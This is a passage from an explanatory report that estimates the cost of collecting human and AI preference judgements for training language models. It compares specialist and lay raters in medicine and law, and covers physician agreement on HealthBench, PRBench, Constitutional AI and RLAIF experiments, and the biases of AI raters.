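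Mercor, by contrast, projected growth, telling investors to expect annualised revenue of $2.8 billion by the end of 2026. According to Foody, it had passed that figure by November. In the first half of the year, foundation-model companies paid Mercor alone more than OpenAI had planned to spend on all its data in 2024. This is hard to reconcile with a general decline in spending, but it doesn't directly contradict OpenAI's forecast, because the payments came from several developers and OpenAI's share has not been reported.

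The two sets of figures may also measure different things. PC Gamer doesn't define "acquiring training data", which could mean licences for newspapers and books, payments to vendors such as Mercor, or both. If the spending is mainly on licences, the forecast doesn't show what OpenAI expected to spend on raters. If it includes payments for raters, OpenAI may have expected AI-generated data to replace some of them, as PC Gamer speculates.

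At $8.33 per comparison, even the lower budget of $200 million a year would pay for 24 million specialist comparisons, about 17 times the total number of comparisons Meta collected for Llama 2.

### What pre-training text would have cost

Kandpal and Raffel (2025), in *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data*, make a claim that sounds like Zhu and Kang's but concerns a different kind of data. They estimate that paying people to write the training datasets of 64 language models from scratch, even at very low wages, would have cost 10 to 1,000 times as much as training the models.

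Most of this text comes from books, websites, academic papers and computer code that people wrote for other reasons, and developers seldom paid for it. At one cent a word, a trillion words would cost $10 billion, so the size of the estimate isn't surprising. Kandpal and Raffel use the estimate to argue that developers should compensate the people who wrote the text. If courts or legislators agreed, developers could face a very large new cost, but it would be for the text that models learn from before raters judge any of the models' answers.

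## How expert feedback in medicine and law changes the costs

Comparisons by doctors and lawyers cost more because these experts are paid more per hour and usually take longer on each comparison. Suppose a specialist earns $150 an hour and takes 15 minutes to compare two answers about a drug interaction or a contract clause. If two specialists judge each pair and overhead again brings the total to 1.5 times their pay, each pair costs $150 × 0.25 × 2 × 1.5 = $112.50 before fixed costs.

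| | Generalist | Specialist |
|---|---|---|
| Hourly pay | $20 | $150 |
| Time per judgement | 3 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Price of one judgement, with overhead | $1.50 | $56.25 |
| Raters per pair | 3 | 2 |
| Price per pair | $4.50 | $112.50 |
| Price of 10,000 pairs | $45,000 | $1,125,000 |

A single specialist judgement costs 37.5 times as much as a generalist one, because the specialist is paid 7.5 times as much per hour and takes five times as long. This figure depends heavily on the assumption that the specialist takes 15 minutes. The $8.33 specialist comparison in the earlier example took only three minutes, which may be enough for a short question about a common drug but not for one that requires the rater to consult a clinical guideline.

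### When one expert beats many lay raters

For the price of one expert judgement, a developer can buy 37 judgements from lay raters, meaning people without training in the subject. Which purchase is better depends on how often each kind of rater is right. Information theory offers a common unit, the bit. If either answer is equally likely to be the better one, a rater who always knows which it is supplies one bit per pair, and a rater who guesses supplies none. A rater who is right with probability q supplies at most

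information = 1 − H(q), where H(q) = −q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q)

The binary entropy, H, measures the uncertainty that remains after the rater has chosen. For a specialist who is right 90% of the time, H is 0.47 bits, so the judgement supplies 0.53 bits of information. A lay rater who is right 60% of the time supplies 0.029 bits. Near 50% accuracy, the information grows with the square of the rater's edge over guessing, so a rater who is right 55% of the time supplies a quarter as much as one who is right 60% of the time, or 0.007 bits.

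| Rater | Accuracy | Bits per judgement | Price per judgement | Price per bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist | 90% | 0.531 | $56.25 | $106 |
| Lay rater | 70% | 0.119 | $1.50 | $13 |
| Lay rater | 60% | 0.029 | $1.50 | $52 |
| Lay rater | 55% | 0.007 | $1.50 | $208 |

One expert judgement therefore carries as much information as about 18 judgements from lay raters who are right 60% of the time, or 73 from those who are right 55% of the time. Since the expert judgement costs 37.5 times as much, it is worth buying in the second case but not the first. The two cost the same per bit when lay raters are right about 57% of the time. If the expert took three minutes instead of 15, this break-even point would rise to about 66%, so experts would be worth hiring in more cases.

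The figure of 18 is a minimum because it assumes that each lay judgement concerns a different pair. A second vote on the same pair partly repeats the first. To get one pair right 90% of the time by majority vote, a developer needs about 40 raters who are each right 60% of the time, and they cost $60, slightly more than the expert. If the raters are right only 55% of the time, the developer needs about 163 of them, who cost $245. Hiring experts is therefore more likely to save money on a test set, where each label has to be correct, than on a training set.

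### Mistakes that most lay people share

These calculations assume that raters make their mistakes independently, which is often false in medicine. For example, many people believe that antibiotics work against flu. If one answer recommends them and the other correctly says they won't help, a large panel of lay raters may confidently pick the wrong one.

An average can hide such questions. Suppose lay raters are right 70% of the time on four fifths of the medical pairs, but a common misconception leads 80% of them to the wrong answer on the remaining fifth. Their average accuracy is 60%, as in the table. A large enough panel will get the first group of pairs right and the second wrong, so its accuracy can't exceed 80%, however much the developer spends. A single specialist who is right 90% of the time is more accurate than a panel of a thousand of these lay raters.

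The entropy formula does not reveal this. It assigns the same 0.28 bits to a rater who is right 20% of the time as to one who is right 80% of the time, because a developer who knew that a rater was usually wrong could reverse the votes. But finding out which votes to reverse takes an expert. A sensible precaution is to have a specialist check a sample of lay verdicts in each topic before deciding whom to hire for the rest. Checking 200 verdicts in a topic costs $11,250, so a developer could test ten topics for a tenth of the $1.125 million bill and hire specialists only where the lay verdicts fail the check.

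Specialists can share mistakes too. If most doctors learned a treatment that later trials discredited, having more doctors of the same generation rate an answer about it won't correct the label.

### How often physicians agree

The 90% accuracy assumed for specialists is a guess, but it can be checked with HealthBench, a test of medical answers that OpenAI released in 2025. It contains 5,000 conversations and 48,562 criteria written by 262 physicians (*Linking Knowledge to Care*, 2026), who worked in 60 countries (*Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain*, 2025). The physicians listed what a good answer to each conversation should contain, rather than choosing between two answers, and a language model checks answers against the list. If each criterion took five minutes to write, the full set would have cost about $910,000 at the rates above.

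OpenAI also had physicians judge whether answers met specific criteria. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 of these judgements by 186 physicians. The judgements covered 29,511 cases, each combining a conversation, an answer and a criterion, and the physicians disagreed in 22.5% of them.

The physicians agreed in the other 77.5% of cases, but chance alone would produce much of that agreement. They marked criteria as met 77% of the time, and two people marking them as met at random at that rate would agree in about 65% of cases. Correcting for chance gives a kappa of roughly 0.37, compared with about 0.45 for InstructGPT's raters. The two groups had different tasks, so this doesn't show that doctors are worse raters, but doctors clearly still disagree with one another.

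Borgohain and Mariathas report that HealthBench's own analysis found lower agreement between physicians, at 55% to 75%. The figure is probably lower because that analysis used a measure that gives the rarer "not met" verdicts as much weight as the common ones.

If two physicians are equally accurate and make independent mistakes, agreement in 77.5% of cases means that each is right about 87% of the time. The assumed 90% therefore looks slightly high but reasonable. If physicians share some mistakes, however, their accuracy is below 87%.

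Physicians disagreed more often when information was missing. Borgohain and Mariathas found disagreement in 28.0% of cases where the conversation was ambiguous or lacked context, such as details about the patient, compared with 13.2% where nothing was uncertain and 13.4% where medicine itself had no clear answer. Doctors can apparently agree that an answer handles an open medical question well, but they fill in missing details differently.

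By the same calculation as before, each physician is right about 93% of the time on clear questions, which gives 0.63 bits per judgement, and 83% of the time on questions with missing information, which gives 0.35 bits. Adding the patient's age and current medicines to a prompt costs very little, so it is probably one of the cheapest ways to get more from a doctor's time. It won't remove most disagreement, though, because these categories explained only about 3% of the variation between cases.

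### What the newer medical tests add

HealthBench Professional, OpenAI's 2026 successor to HealthBench, focuses on questions that clinicians ask. Cruz and Rey-Blanco (2026), in *MDIA*, describe how OpenAI reduced 15,079 conversations between clinicians and models to 525 test cases. OpenAI therefore collected about 29 conversations for each test case. Physicians wrote separate criteria for each case, according to *InclusionMed* (2026). If each conversation had taken a physician ten minutes at $150 an hour, plus overhead, the conversations alone would have cost about $1,080 per test case.

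Physicians' answers scored 43.7% on this test, compared with 48.1% for GPT-5.4 and 59.0% for ChatGPT for Clinicians, OpenAI's product for doctors. The original HealthBench had shown the same change a year earlier. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*, physicians improved answers from OpenAI's September 2024 models by editing them, but by April 2025 newer models were outscoring physicians without any help.

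Paying doctors to write ideal answers for a strong model therefore looks like a poor investment. The scores are weaker evidence about the value of their judgement, since physicians also wrote the criteria on which their colleagues did badly. Doctors don't normally write chat-style answers, so the format puts them at a disadvantage. Cruz and Rey-Blanco also point out that OpenAI is testing its own products here, although they themselves work for a company with a competing system.

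### Lay people and experts judging the same answers

To determine how much an expert is worth, researchers would have to give lay people and physicians the same pairs and compare both groups' choices with verified answers. The studies described here come close, but most asked the two groups different questions, so none provides a reliable value of q for lay raters.

The case for experts is strongest when answers sound good. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), ten lay people and five physicians rated several commercial models' answers to questions written in the style of patients. The lay people rated every model favourably and hardly distinguished between them. When a rater gives everything high marks, the ratings provide almost no information about which answer is better. Lay people found ChatGPT's answers harder to understand when physicians considered them more accurate and complete,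 so training on lay ratings of clarity could make answers less accurate. For Gemini, however, lay people trusted the more accurate answers more. Neither pattern is certain, because there were only ten lay raters, mostly young Europeans.

Physicians and patients can value very different things. In *Can "AI" Be a Doctor?* (2026), experts gave physicians' answers a perfect 5.0 for accuracy, style and precision, while patients gave the same answers 2.5 for trust, 2.1 for ease of understanding and 2.3 for emotional tone. Both groups are right, because a correct answer is still a bad one for a public chatbot if the patient can't follow it. Paying a second doctor to check the answer's accuracy won't reveal that problem.

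When two answers are about equally accurate, lay people may also have good reasons to prefer one. In *Physician vs. AI-generated messages in urology*, five volunteers without medical training ranked answers from two chatbots and four urologists to 20 questions about an enlarged prostate. They preferred the chatbots' answers, with an average rank of 2.6 against 3.9, and found them more empathetic. Two experts scored the chatbots 4.5 for accuracy and the urologists 4.6, which was not a significant difference. A developer could therefore learn about tone from the volunteers' choices without rewarding less accurate answers.

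In *Application of AI Chatbot in Responding to Asynchronous Text-Based Messages From Patients*, a patient panel rated replies from physicians and a chatbot to messages from people with cancer. The panel trusted both about equally on general education. On medical decisions, it rated 49% of the chatbot's replies as slightly trustworthy or not trustworthy at all, compared with 7% of the physicians' replies. This is evidence that fluent text doesn't always mislead lay raters, although distrusting a reply isn't the same as finding its error.

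*Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication*, a systematic review, reports that patients often appreciated the extra detail in chatbot answers, while physicians in one of the studies it covers flagged a small number of ChatGPT's answers as potentially harmful. A developer that trains mostly on lay preferences can expect longer and friendlier answers, but still needs someone to catch the few that could cause harm.

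### Whether credentials predict better labels

In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, a beginner, an advanced evaluator and an expert judged physicians' and ChatGPT's answers to 70 questions about medicines. Their judgments suggest that choosing the better answer takes less knowledge than finding what is wrong with it.

| Evaluator | Preferred the physician's answer | Found a factual error in ChatGPT's answer | Found a factual error in the physician's answer |
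|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 98.6% | 45.7% | 5.7% |
| Advanced | 97.1% | 32.9% | 7.1% |
| Expert | 100% | 55.7% | 17.1% |

The three evaluators almost always agreed on preferences, so the developer could have hired the beginner and saved the difference in pay. Their agreement on factual errors was too low to be reliable. The expert found three times as many errors in the physicians' answers as the beginner did, but the advanced evaluator reported fewer in ChatGPT's answers than the beginner. There was only one evaluator at each level, so these differences may reflect individual habits rather than training. The pairs were also very easy to judge, because the physicians' answers were clearly better almost every time. The beginner might do much worse on pairs from two strong models, which would be closer in quality.

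There is little evidence that it is worth paying extra for physicians whose specialty closely matches the case. Borgohain and Mariathas found that physicians disagreed no less often when they judged cases in their apparent specialty. Differences between individual physicians accounted for 2.4% of the variation in verdicts. Removing the votes of the seven most unusual physicians lowered the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points, so a vendor can't reduce disagreement much by removing a few bad raters.

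The dataset doesn't list the physicians' specialties, so Borgohain and Mariathas inferred them from the cases each physician had judged, and they warn that the test could easily miss a real effect. Disagreement is also an imperfect measure of accuracy, because five family doctors might agree on a wrong answer about a rare heart condition that a cardiologist would correct. Still, a developer that pays $250 an hour instead of $110 for every medical question is probably wasting money. It makes more sense to start with general physicians and send the unusual cases to a specialist.

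### What makes legal judgements expensive

A legal answer that is correct in one place can be wrong in another. Many US states let an employer enforce a reasonable clause that stops an employee from joining a competitor, but California generally treats such clauses as void. A rater can't reliably compare two answers about such a clause unless the prompt names the state and the rater knows its law.

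A legal dataset has to cover many jurisdictions, as *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025) shows. For this dataset, 182 professionals wrote 1,100 tasks in law and finance for Scale AI, together with 19,356 criteria for judging the answers. Contributors to the legal part held a law degree. The tasks cover 114 countries and territories and 47 US jurisdictions. One task on each of the 12 legal topics in each US jurisdiction would require 564 tasks, but the dataset has only 500 legal tasks for all countries. At $112.50 a pair, buying 1,000 comparisons for each of 50 jurisdictions would cost $5.6 million.

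Comparisons may transfer between jurisdictions with similar laws, as they do between languages, but not where the rules conflict. Akyürek and colleagues encouraged contributors to name the jurisdiction in their questions, which also made the criteria less subjective. Developers can do the same at almost no cost.

Some legal questions have no settled answer when the rater sees them. The tasks include forecasts, such as how likely an appeals court is to reverse a decision, and good lawyers can disagree about these until the court rules. The criteria therefore reward answers that state their assumptions or explain how the outcome changes with the facts. Raters who compare answers need similar instructions, or each will favour the answer that matches their own prediction, and the developer will pay for data that records lawyers' guesses.

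Even with detailed criteria, experts disagreed fairly often. On 101 tasks, two experts marked which criteria the answers of GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had met, and they agreed with a kappa of 0.589. If their mistakes were independent and both verdicts were about equally common, each expert was right about 88% of the time, much like HealthBench's physicians. Using 88% instead of 90% in the earlier calculation leaves the break-even accuracy for lay raters at about 57%.

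Akyürek and colleagues also report 93.9% agreement between experts on whether the criteria were valid. This is better read as an approval rate, because a reviewer who is shown a finished criterion rejects it only after finding a fault in it. That is an easier test to pass than one in which two people judge an answer separately. The figure still suggests that experts can agree on what a good answer should contain even when they disagree on whether a particular answer contains it.

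For each task, one expert wrote the question and criteria, a second reviewed and edited them, and a third, independent expert checked the final criteria. If those steps took three hours, one hour and half an hour, each task would cost about $1,000 at $150 an hour plus overhead, and the 500 legal tasks would cost about $506,000.

### Client secrets and long documents

The most realistic prompts would come from lawyers' case files and doctors' patient records, but both professions have a duty of confidentiality and can't simply pass these to a vendor. Akyürek and colleagues had professionals write new questions inspired by their work. That avoids most of the confidentiality risk, but an invented dispute usually has tidier facts than a real one. A developer that wants real files has to pay for permission, removal of identifying details, and secure software for the raters. These costs are mostly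 fixed, so they add more to the cost of each prompt when the batch is small.

Reading is the other large expense. A 20,000-word contract takes 83 minutes to read at the 240 words a minute assumed earlier, and lawyers often read contracts more slowly than that. At $150 an hour plus overhead, one reading costs about $313, so two raters add $625 to the cost of the first pair. If they judge ten pairs about the same contract, the reading cost falls to about $63 per pair.

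Reusing the contract saves a lot of money, but the reward model then trains on ten pairs about one document instead of pairs about ten different documents, and new prompts usually improve it more than extra pairs for old ones. Three to five well-chosen questions per contract may be a reasonable compromise. Few PRBench tasks came with reference texts, so its design is a poor guide to the cost of document-heavy legal work.

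### What a second expert adds

The $112.50 price per pair covers two specialists, but adding the second doesn't automatically make the label more accurate. If each is right 90% of the time and their mistakes are independent, they agree on 82% of pairs. If the developer chooses between their answers at random on the other 18%, overall accuracy stays at 90%, the same as with one specialist at half the price. The second opinion is useful only if the developer handles the disagreements in a better way.

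| What the developer does | Cost per usable pair | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|
| Hires one specialist | $56.25 | 90% |
| Hires two and picks at random when they disagree | $112.50 | 90% |
| Hires two, and a third when they disagree | $122.63 | 97.2% |
| Hires two and discards pairs on which they disagree | $137.20 | 98.8% |

For a test set, hiring a third specialist only when the first two disagree is the best value. It adds about $10 to the average cost per pair and removes nearly three quarters of the errors. Discarding the pairs they disagree on gives slightly cleaner labels, but it costs more per usable pair and removes the difficult questions that the developer hired experts to judge. For training, the developer may do better with one specialist per pair and twice as many pairs.

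Two raters can't settle a disagreement by majority vote. In HealthBench, exactly two physicians had given a verdict in 94.1% of the cases that Borgohain and Mariathas analysed, so most disagreements were ties. By contrast, pooling several physicians' judgements settled most of the labels in *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026). The physicians agreed less on how difficult the questions were, which is more subjective.

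The value of a second expert's opinion depends heavily on what the developer asks the experts to judge. For *MATRI* (2026), up to three experts rated each answer from a maternal health assistant. Their agreement, measured by weighted kappa, was 0.45 for correctness but only 0.14 for the quality of communication, though the exact values are uncertain because the sample had only 59 answers. A second expert can help find a medical mistake, but their view of the tone is mostly another person's taste. Patients would be cheaper and arguably better judges of tone.

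Experts sometimes judge the same case differently the second time they see it. Borgohain and Mariathas cite research in which pathologists looked at the same breast biopsies twice. For a borderline diagnosis called atypia, they repeated their verdict only 53% of the time. With verdicts this inconsistent, a second specialist may disagree with the first without having noticed anything the first one missed. No physician in the HealthBench data judged the same case twice, so it is impossible to say how much of the 22.5% comes from such inconsistency.

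### Choosing a mix of seniority

Developers can split a budget among raters with different levels of expertise, rather than hiring only lay raters or only senior doctors. *Active Domain Knowledge Acquisition with 100-Dollar Budget* (Wu, Moraffah and colleagues, 2025) tested how to divide a small budget among experts who charge different prices. The study used a language model with 7 billion parameters and questions from biomedical papers published in 2024, after the model's training data ended. The experts supplied answers for training rather than comparisons, but developers collecting comparisons face the same problem of choosing whom to ask.

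The team included one medical doctor and four PhD-level researchers. Wu and colleagues set prices for their answers in the ratio 5:2:1, based on typical salaries for a doctor, a senior researcher and a junior one. The doctor's answers were priced at 50 cents each, the senior researcher's at 20 cents and the juniors' at 10 cents, so a budget of $100 could buy 200 answers from the doctor or 1,000 from the juniors. These prices were notional, since the experts answered during their normal working hours without extra pay. At the worked example's price of $56.25 per judgement, $100 would buy only one judgement from the doctor.

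The method first estimates who can answer each question. It learns from authorship, treating the author of a paper as qualified to answer questions about it. It doesn't treat everyone else as unqualified, because a cancer researcher may well know the answer to a question from a colleague's paper. A reinforcement learning program then chooses pairs of questions and experts, and receives a reward for each batch:

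reward = (improvement in the model × variety of the questions) ÷ price of the answers

If several experts could answer a question, it goes to the one with the best estimated match. The variety term makes the program less likely to buy two answers that teach the model nearly the same thing.

Wu and colleagues compared this with simpler rules in a trial with the five human experts. Some of those rules used LESS, an existing method that selects the questions likely to improve the model most. A language model judged whether the trained model's answers captured the meaning of the correct ones.

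| Choice of questions | Choice of expert | Answers judged correct |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Random | 7.5% |
| LESS | Random | 9.2% |
| LESS | Cheapest | 11.4% |
| LESS | Best match | 12.5% |
| New method | New method | 15.2% |

The best-matching expert did slightly better than the cheapest one, but the gap was not much larger than the variation between repeated runs. A larger simulation also gave no clear winner. Averaged over six ways of choosing questions, the cheapest expert led 10.1% to 9.2% under one AI judge, and the best-matching expert led 9.9% to 9.4% under another. The new method did better than always hiring the cheapest expert or always hiring the best-matching one, because it weighs price, knowledge and repetition together.

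The study is a proof of concept rather than a guide to real budgets. The model was old and small, and even the best version answered just 15.2% of the questions correctly. The simulation also relied on another language model to decide which experts were capable of answering. Training used four powerful graphics processors, and renting them at $2 an hour each would cost another $100 after about 12 hours. That would be trivial beside a bill of $1.125 million, but it makes little sense for a project that has only $100.

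The 5:2:1 ratio is still useful for planning. If a doctor's judgement costs $56.25 and is right 90% of the time, the entropy formula gives the accuracy the other raters need to provide as much information per dollar.

| Rater | Price per judgement | Accuracy needed to match the doctor |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor | $56.25 | 90% |
| Senior researcher | $22.50 | 76% |
| Junior researcher | $11.25 | 69% |

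A developer can estimate these accuracies from a few hundred pairs with labels it trusts, then combine the levels. Suppose junior researchers are right 75% of the time. Two of them judge every pair, and a doctor decides when they disagree, which happens on 37.5% of pairs. This gives 90% correct labels, the same as a single doctor, at an average of $43.59 per pair, which is 23% less than the doctor alone would cost.

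The arithmetic again assumes that the juniors make mistakes independently. If both learned the same outdated rule, they will agree on the wrong answer and the doctor will never see the pair. Sending the doctor a random 5% of the pairs on which the juniors agree adds about $1.76 to the average price. If the doctor overturns many of their verdicts on one topic, the developer should stop using juniors for it.

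## Replacing human raters with AI raters

A language model can compare two answers for a cent or two, compared with $1.50 for a generalist and $56.25 for a specialist in the earlier examples. Developers have trained chatbots on such comparisons since 2022, and in several experiments the results were about as good as with human labels. But an AI rater tends to repeat its mistakes. Buying more of its labels doesn't remove those mistakes, and developers still need people to find them.

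### How an AI rater compares two answers

Suppose a developer wants an AI rater to judge the two answers about ibuprofen and blood-pressure tablets. The developer writes a prompt containing a principle, such as "choose the answer that a careful pharmacist would give", followed by the user's question and the two answers, numbered 1 and 2. The prompt ends with "Preferred answer:" so that the AI rater will write a number next.

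A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). The developer takes the probabilities of "1" and "2" and rescales them to add up to 100%. Because the order of the answers can affect the result, the developer swaps them, asks again and averages the two results. If answer A gets 80% when listed first and 60% when listed second, its average is 70%.

This average is called a soft label. A human rater's choice between two answers usually says only which one won, while a soft label also records by how much. The reward model trains on it with a version of the earlier error formula:

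error = −q log P − (1 − q) log(1 − P)

Here q is the soft label and P is the reward model's predicted probability that A is better. The error is smallest when P equals q, so a label of 70% trains the reward model to score A higher than B by log(0.7/0.3), or 0.85. A label of 100% would push the two scores apart without limit. After this step, training continues as it does with human comparisons.

Lee and colleagues, who used this procedure at Google, also had the AI rater explain its reasoning before choosing. On summaries of Reddit posts, reasoning and more detailed instructions together raised its agreement with human raters from 76.1% to 78.0%. Though the gain was small, people preferred the model trained on the better labels 59% of the time. Other ways of using more compute lowered agreement. Averaging 16 explanations per comparison reduced it to between 72.8% and 76.2%, and putting eight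 worked examples in the prompt reduced it to 69.8%.

### Constitutional AI

Anthropic introduced the method in *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022). The researchers wanted a chatbot that would refuse harmful requests and explain why, without paying people to judge which answers were harmful. They wrote 16 principles, called a constitution, and trained the model in two stages.

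In the first stage, the model answered prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. It then criticised its answer in light of a randomly chosen principle and rewrote it, four times for each prompt. Anthropic trained a new model on the rewritten answers. In the second stage, the new model wrote two answers to each prompt, and another language model chose between them. Under one principle, it chose the answer that a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would be more likely to give. The team drew a new principle for each pair, which made the resulting reward model more reliable than using a single principle throughout.

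People still made 43% of the comparisons used to train the reward model. They made the 135,296 about helpfulness, and AI raters made the 182,831 about harm. At $1.50 each, the human comparisons would have cost about $203,000, and paying people for the harm comparisons too would have added about $274,000.

Crowdworkers found the finished model less harmful than models trained on human judgements of harm, at the same level of helpfulness. However, Bai and colleagues told these crowdworkers to prefer an explained refusal to an evasive one, whereas the raters who produced the older training data had rewarded evasive answers. Some of the new model's advantage therefore comes from being trained toward the behaviour the crowdworkers were told to prefer. With AI feedback, a developer that changes its mind about evasiveness can rewrite a principle and relabel all 182,831 pairs for about $2,000, at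 1.1 cents each, instead of hiring raters again.

When trained for too long, the model became overly harsh or added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of its answers to provocative prompts. The AI rater was also overconfident when it reasoned before choosing, giving probabilities close to 0% or 100%. Bai and colleagues got better results by restricting these probabilities to between 40% and 60%.

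### The first direct comparison with human labels

*Constitutional AI* changed the training answers, the instructions and the raters together, so it can't show what difference the raters made. Lee and colleagues isolated the raters' effect by training one model on human labels and another on AI labels for the same pairs of responses. They did this for three tasks: summarising Reddit posts, giving helpful answers and giving harmless ones. People then judged the models' responses.

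| Measure | Human labels | AI labels |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries preferred to the starting model's | 73% | 71% |
| Helpful answers preferred to the starting model's | 64% | 63% |
| Answers judged harmless (starting model: 64%) | 76% | 88% |
| Reward model's accuracy on human choices, summaries | 79.3% | 74.2% |
| Reward model's accuracy on human choices, helpfulness | 76.0% | 67.8% |

The differences in the first two rows are not statistically significant, and people who compared the two trained models directly showed no clear preference. Reward models trained on AI labels were less accurate, but the chatbots trained with them were just as good. A developer that rejected AI feedback because of the lower accuracy would have spent more for no visible benefit.

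The AI rater didn't have to be stronger than the model being trained. When Lee and colleagues used a rater of the same size, people still preferred the trained model's summaries to the starting model's 68% of the time. In another version, the AI rater replaced the reward model and scored each new answer from 1 to 10 during training. This achieved a 66% win rate on helpfulness even when the rater and the starting model were identical. Direct scoring avoids out-of-date reward models, but the developer pays for a judgement on every answer, so longer training costs more.

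These results are dated, since the models are from 2023 and the tasks were easy by current standards. Comparing the AI rater's 78% agreement with people to the 73% to 77% agreement between people also overstates the AI rater's performance. Lee and colleagues measured the 78% only on pairs where the human rater had been highly confident, which are easier to judge.

Lee and colleagues calculated the 67-cent cost of a human comparison from Google Cloud's advertised price for classification work, about 11 cents per 50 words, assuming a post and two summaries totalling 304 words. They left out the cost of training raters and any premium for experts. They based their 6-cent AI figure on the 2023 price of GPT-4, although a Google model had done the labelling.

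### What an AI comparison costs now

Providers charge for each token a model reads or writes, and they usually charge more for writing. Prices differ widely between models, but suppose a developer pays $2 per million tokens read and $10 per million written. A comparison in which the AI rater reads 3,000 tokens and writes 500 costs 0.6 cents for reading and 0.5 cents for writing, or 1.1 cents in total. Repeating the comparison with the two responses in the opposite order doubles this to 2.2 cents.

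| Job | Tokens read | Tokens written | One order | Both orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary comparison | 3,000 | 500 | $0.011 | $0.022 |
| Ordinary comparison, extended reasoning | 3,000 | 5,000 | $0.056 | $0.112 |
| 20,000-word contract, extended reasoning | 30,000 | 5,000 | $0.11 | $0.22 |
| Long patient file, extended reasoning | 150,000 | 20,000 | $0.50 | $1.00 |

Extended reasoning makes an ordinary comparison by an AI rater five times as expensive, and adding a whole contract then only doubles the price. For human raters, the contract adds more to the cost than the extra reasoning does, because reading it once takes about $313 of a lawyer's time. AI feedback therefore saves the most on long professional documents, where mistakes are also hardest to notice.

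An AI comparison costs 2.2 cents, which is 68 times cheaper than a generalist's. At five times these token prices, it would still be about 14 times cheaper. At the same prices, Lee and colleagues' figure of 6 cents would fall to about half a cent, because their prompts were short. Lambert, in *Synthetic Data & Distillation*, puts AI feedback from a model such as GPT-4o at under a cent.

### When the AI bill is large

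Low prices encourage developers to ask for far more judgements. In *Direct Nash Optimization*, Rosset and colleagues (2024) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 600,000 prompts in six rounds of about 100,000. The model wrote five answers to each prompt. GPT-4 Turbo scored these and one answer of its own on a six-point scale, and the team trained the model on pairs of answers with clearly different scores.

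In each round, GPT-4 Turbo read about 450 million tokens and wrote 60 million, which cost about $34,000. Renting computers to generate answers from the model being trained cost another $6,000. Over six rounds, the two came to $240,000, and the training itself cost less. The itemised bill does not include the cost of having GPT-4 Turbo write 600,000 answers of its own.

At $2 and $10 per million tokens, the judging would now cost $1,500 a round, or $9,000 in total. That is more than 95% less than before, assuming the developer doesn't spend the savings on longer reasoning or more answers per prompt. Even the original bill was much lower than the cost of human labour. Paying people $1.50 for a single comparison per prompt would have cost $900,000 and covered only two of the six answers.

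Rosset and colleagues warn that a mistake in the AI rater's judgements carries over into every later round, because each version of the model learns from the one before. The only remedy they describe is returning to the round where the mistake began. At their 2024 costs, a developer that discovered after round six that its rating prompt had been faulty since round three would spend $160,000 repeating four rounds. Having people check the AI's ratings would cost a few hundred dollars per round and could catch such a mistake early.

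A developer can also use an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone may download, as the AI rater. *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (Tsai, Nanda and colleagues, 2026) repeated Rosset and colleagues' method with two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. With GPT-4o as the rater, Llama's win rate against GPT-4o rose from 31.7% to 45.3%. With open-weight raters, Llama's gain was 62% as large as with GPT-4o's ratings, and Mistral's was 82% as large. The open-weight raters may be better than these figures suggest, because GPT-4o also judged the final comparisons and may have favoured models trained on its own ratings.

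### Newer evidence from hate-speech detection

*Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues, 2026) compared how people and current language models labeled German TikTok comments about immigration as hostile to immigrants or not. These are category labels rather than comparisons, so the study doesn't show how well a chatbot trained on AI preferences would behave. But it tests the same trade-off between a few expensive labels and many cheap ones.

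The team used the labels to train four small language models to recognise hostile comments. The table gives their macro F1 scores, which combine the share of each category's comments that a classifier finds with the share of its labels that are right. A perfect score is 1.

| Training labels | Labelling cost | german-bert | ModernGBERT | gbert-base | xlm-r-base |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,800 from people | $316 | 0.740 | 0.726 | 0.735 | 0.725 |
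| 3,800 from GPT-5.2 | $4.10 | 0.736 | 0.760 | 0.736 | 0.724 |
| 24,774 from GPT-5.2 | $28 | 0.718 | 0.771 | 0.759 | 0.752 |
| 24,774 from Qwen3.5 | Own computers | 0.739 | 0.748 | 0.724 | 0.730 |

With the same number of labels, GPT-5.2 did about as well as human raters, and clearly better for one of the four classifiers. With more than six times as many labels, it beat human raters on three of the four and still cost less than a tenth as much. Qwen3.5, an open-weight model, did about as well as human raters.

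The reported price of the human training labels is probably too high. Hakimi and colleagues divided the $416 total evenly among 5,000 comments, but several people labelled each of the 1,200 test comments and only one person labelled each training comment. Splitting the total according to time spent instead gives about $165 for the training labels and $250 for the test set. By that estimate, GPT-5.2 would have cost about a sixth as much as people, or a fifth including the $6 spent on finding relevant comments. People needed only about ten seconds per label, so the saving should be larger for comparisons that take several minutes.

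The wording of the task affected both human and AI raters. When asked directly whether a comment was hostile to immigrants, people in a pilot study hardly agreed (a kappa of 0.175), and GPT-5.2 marked 30% of comments as hostile. The team then split the question into whether the comment mentioned immigrants or immigration policy and whether it portrayed these groups negatively. GPT-5.2's share fell to 22%, the same as in the human test set. Rewriting the question costs almost nothing, so a developer should probably try it before paying for a stronger AI rater.

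Classifiers trained on AI labels were more confident when they were wrong than those trained on human labels. They had over 90% confidence in 11% to 30% of their errors when trained on GPT-5.2 labels and 21% to 39% when trained on Qwen3.5 labels, compared with 2% to 14% for human labels. Many moderation systems send only uncertain cases to people, so they would catch fewer of these mistakes. The cost of missed errors could then offset some of the savings on labelling.

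### How AI raters go wrong

AI raters often favour an answer because of its position. Lee and colleagues showed models each pair of answers in both orders. The largest model chose the same position both times in 18% of pairs, almost always the first, while the smallest did so in 56%, nearly always the second. Averaging the results from both orders cancels much of this bias, but it doubles the cost and often leaves a label near 50%, which gives the reward model little to learn from. A small model may therefore be poor value even if it is cheap.

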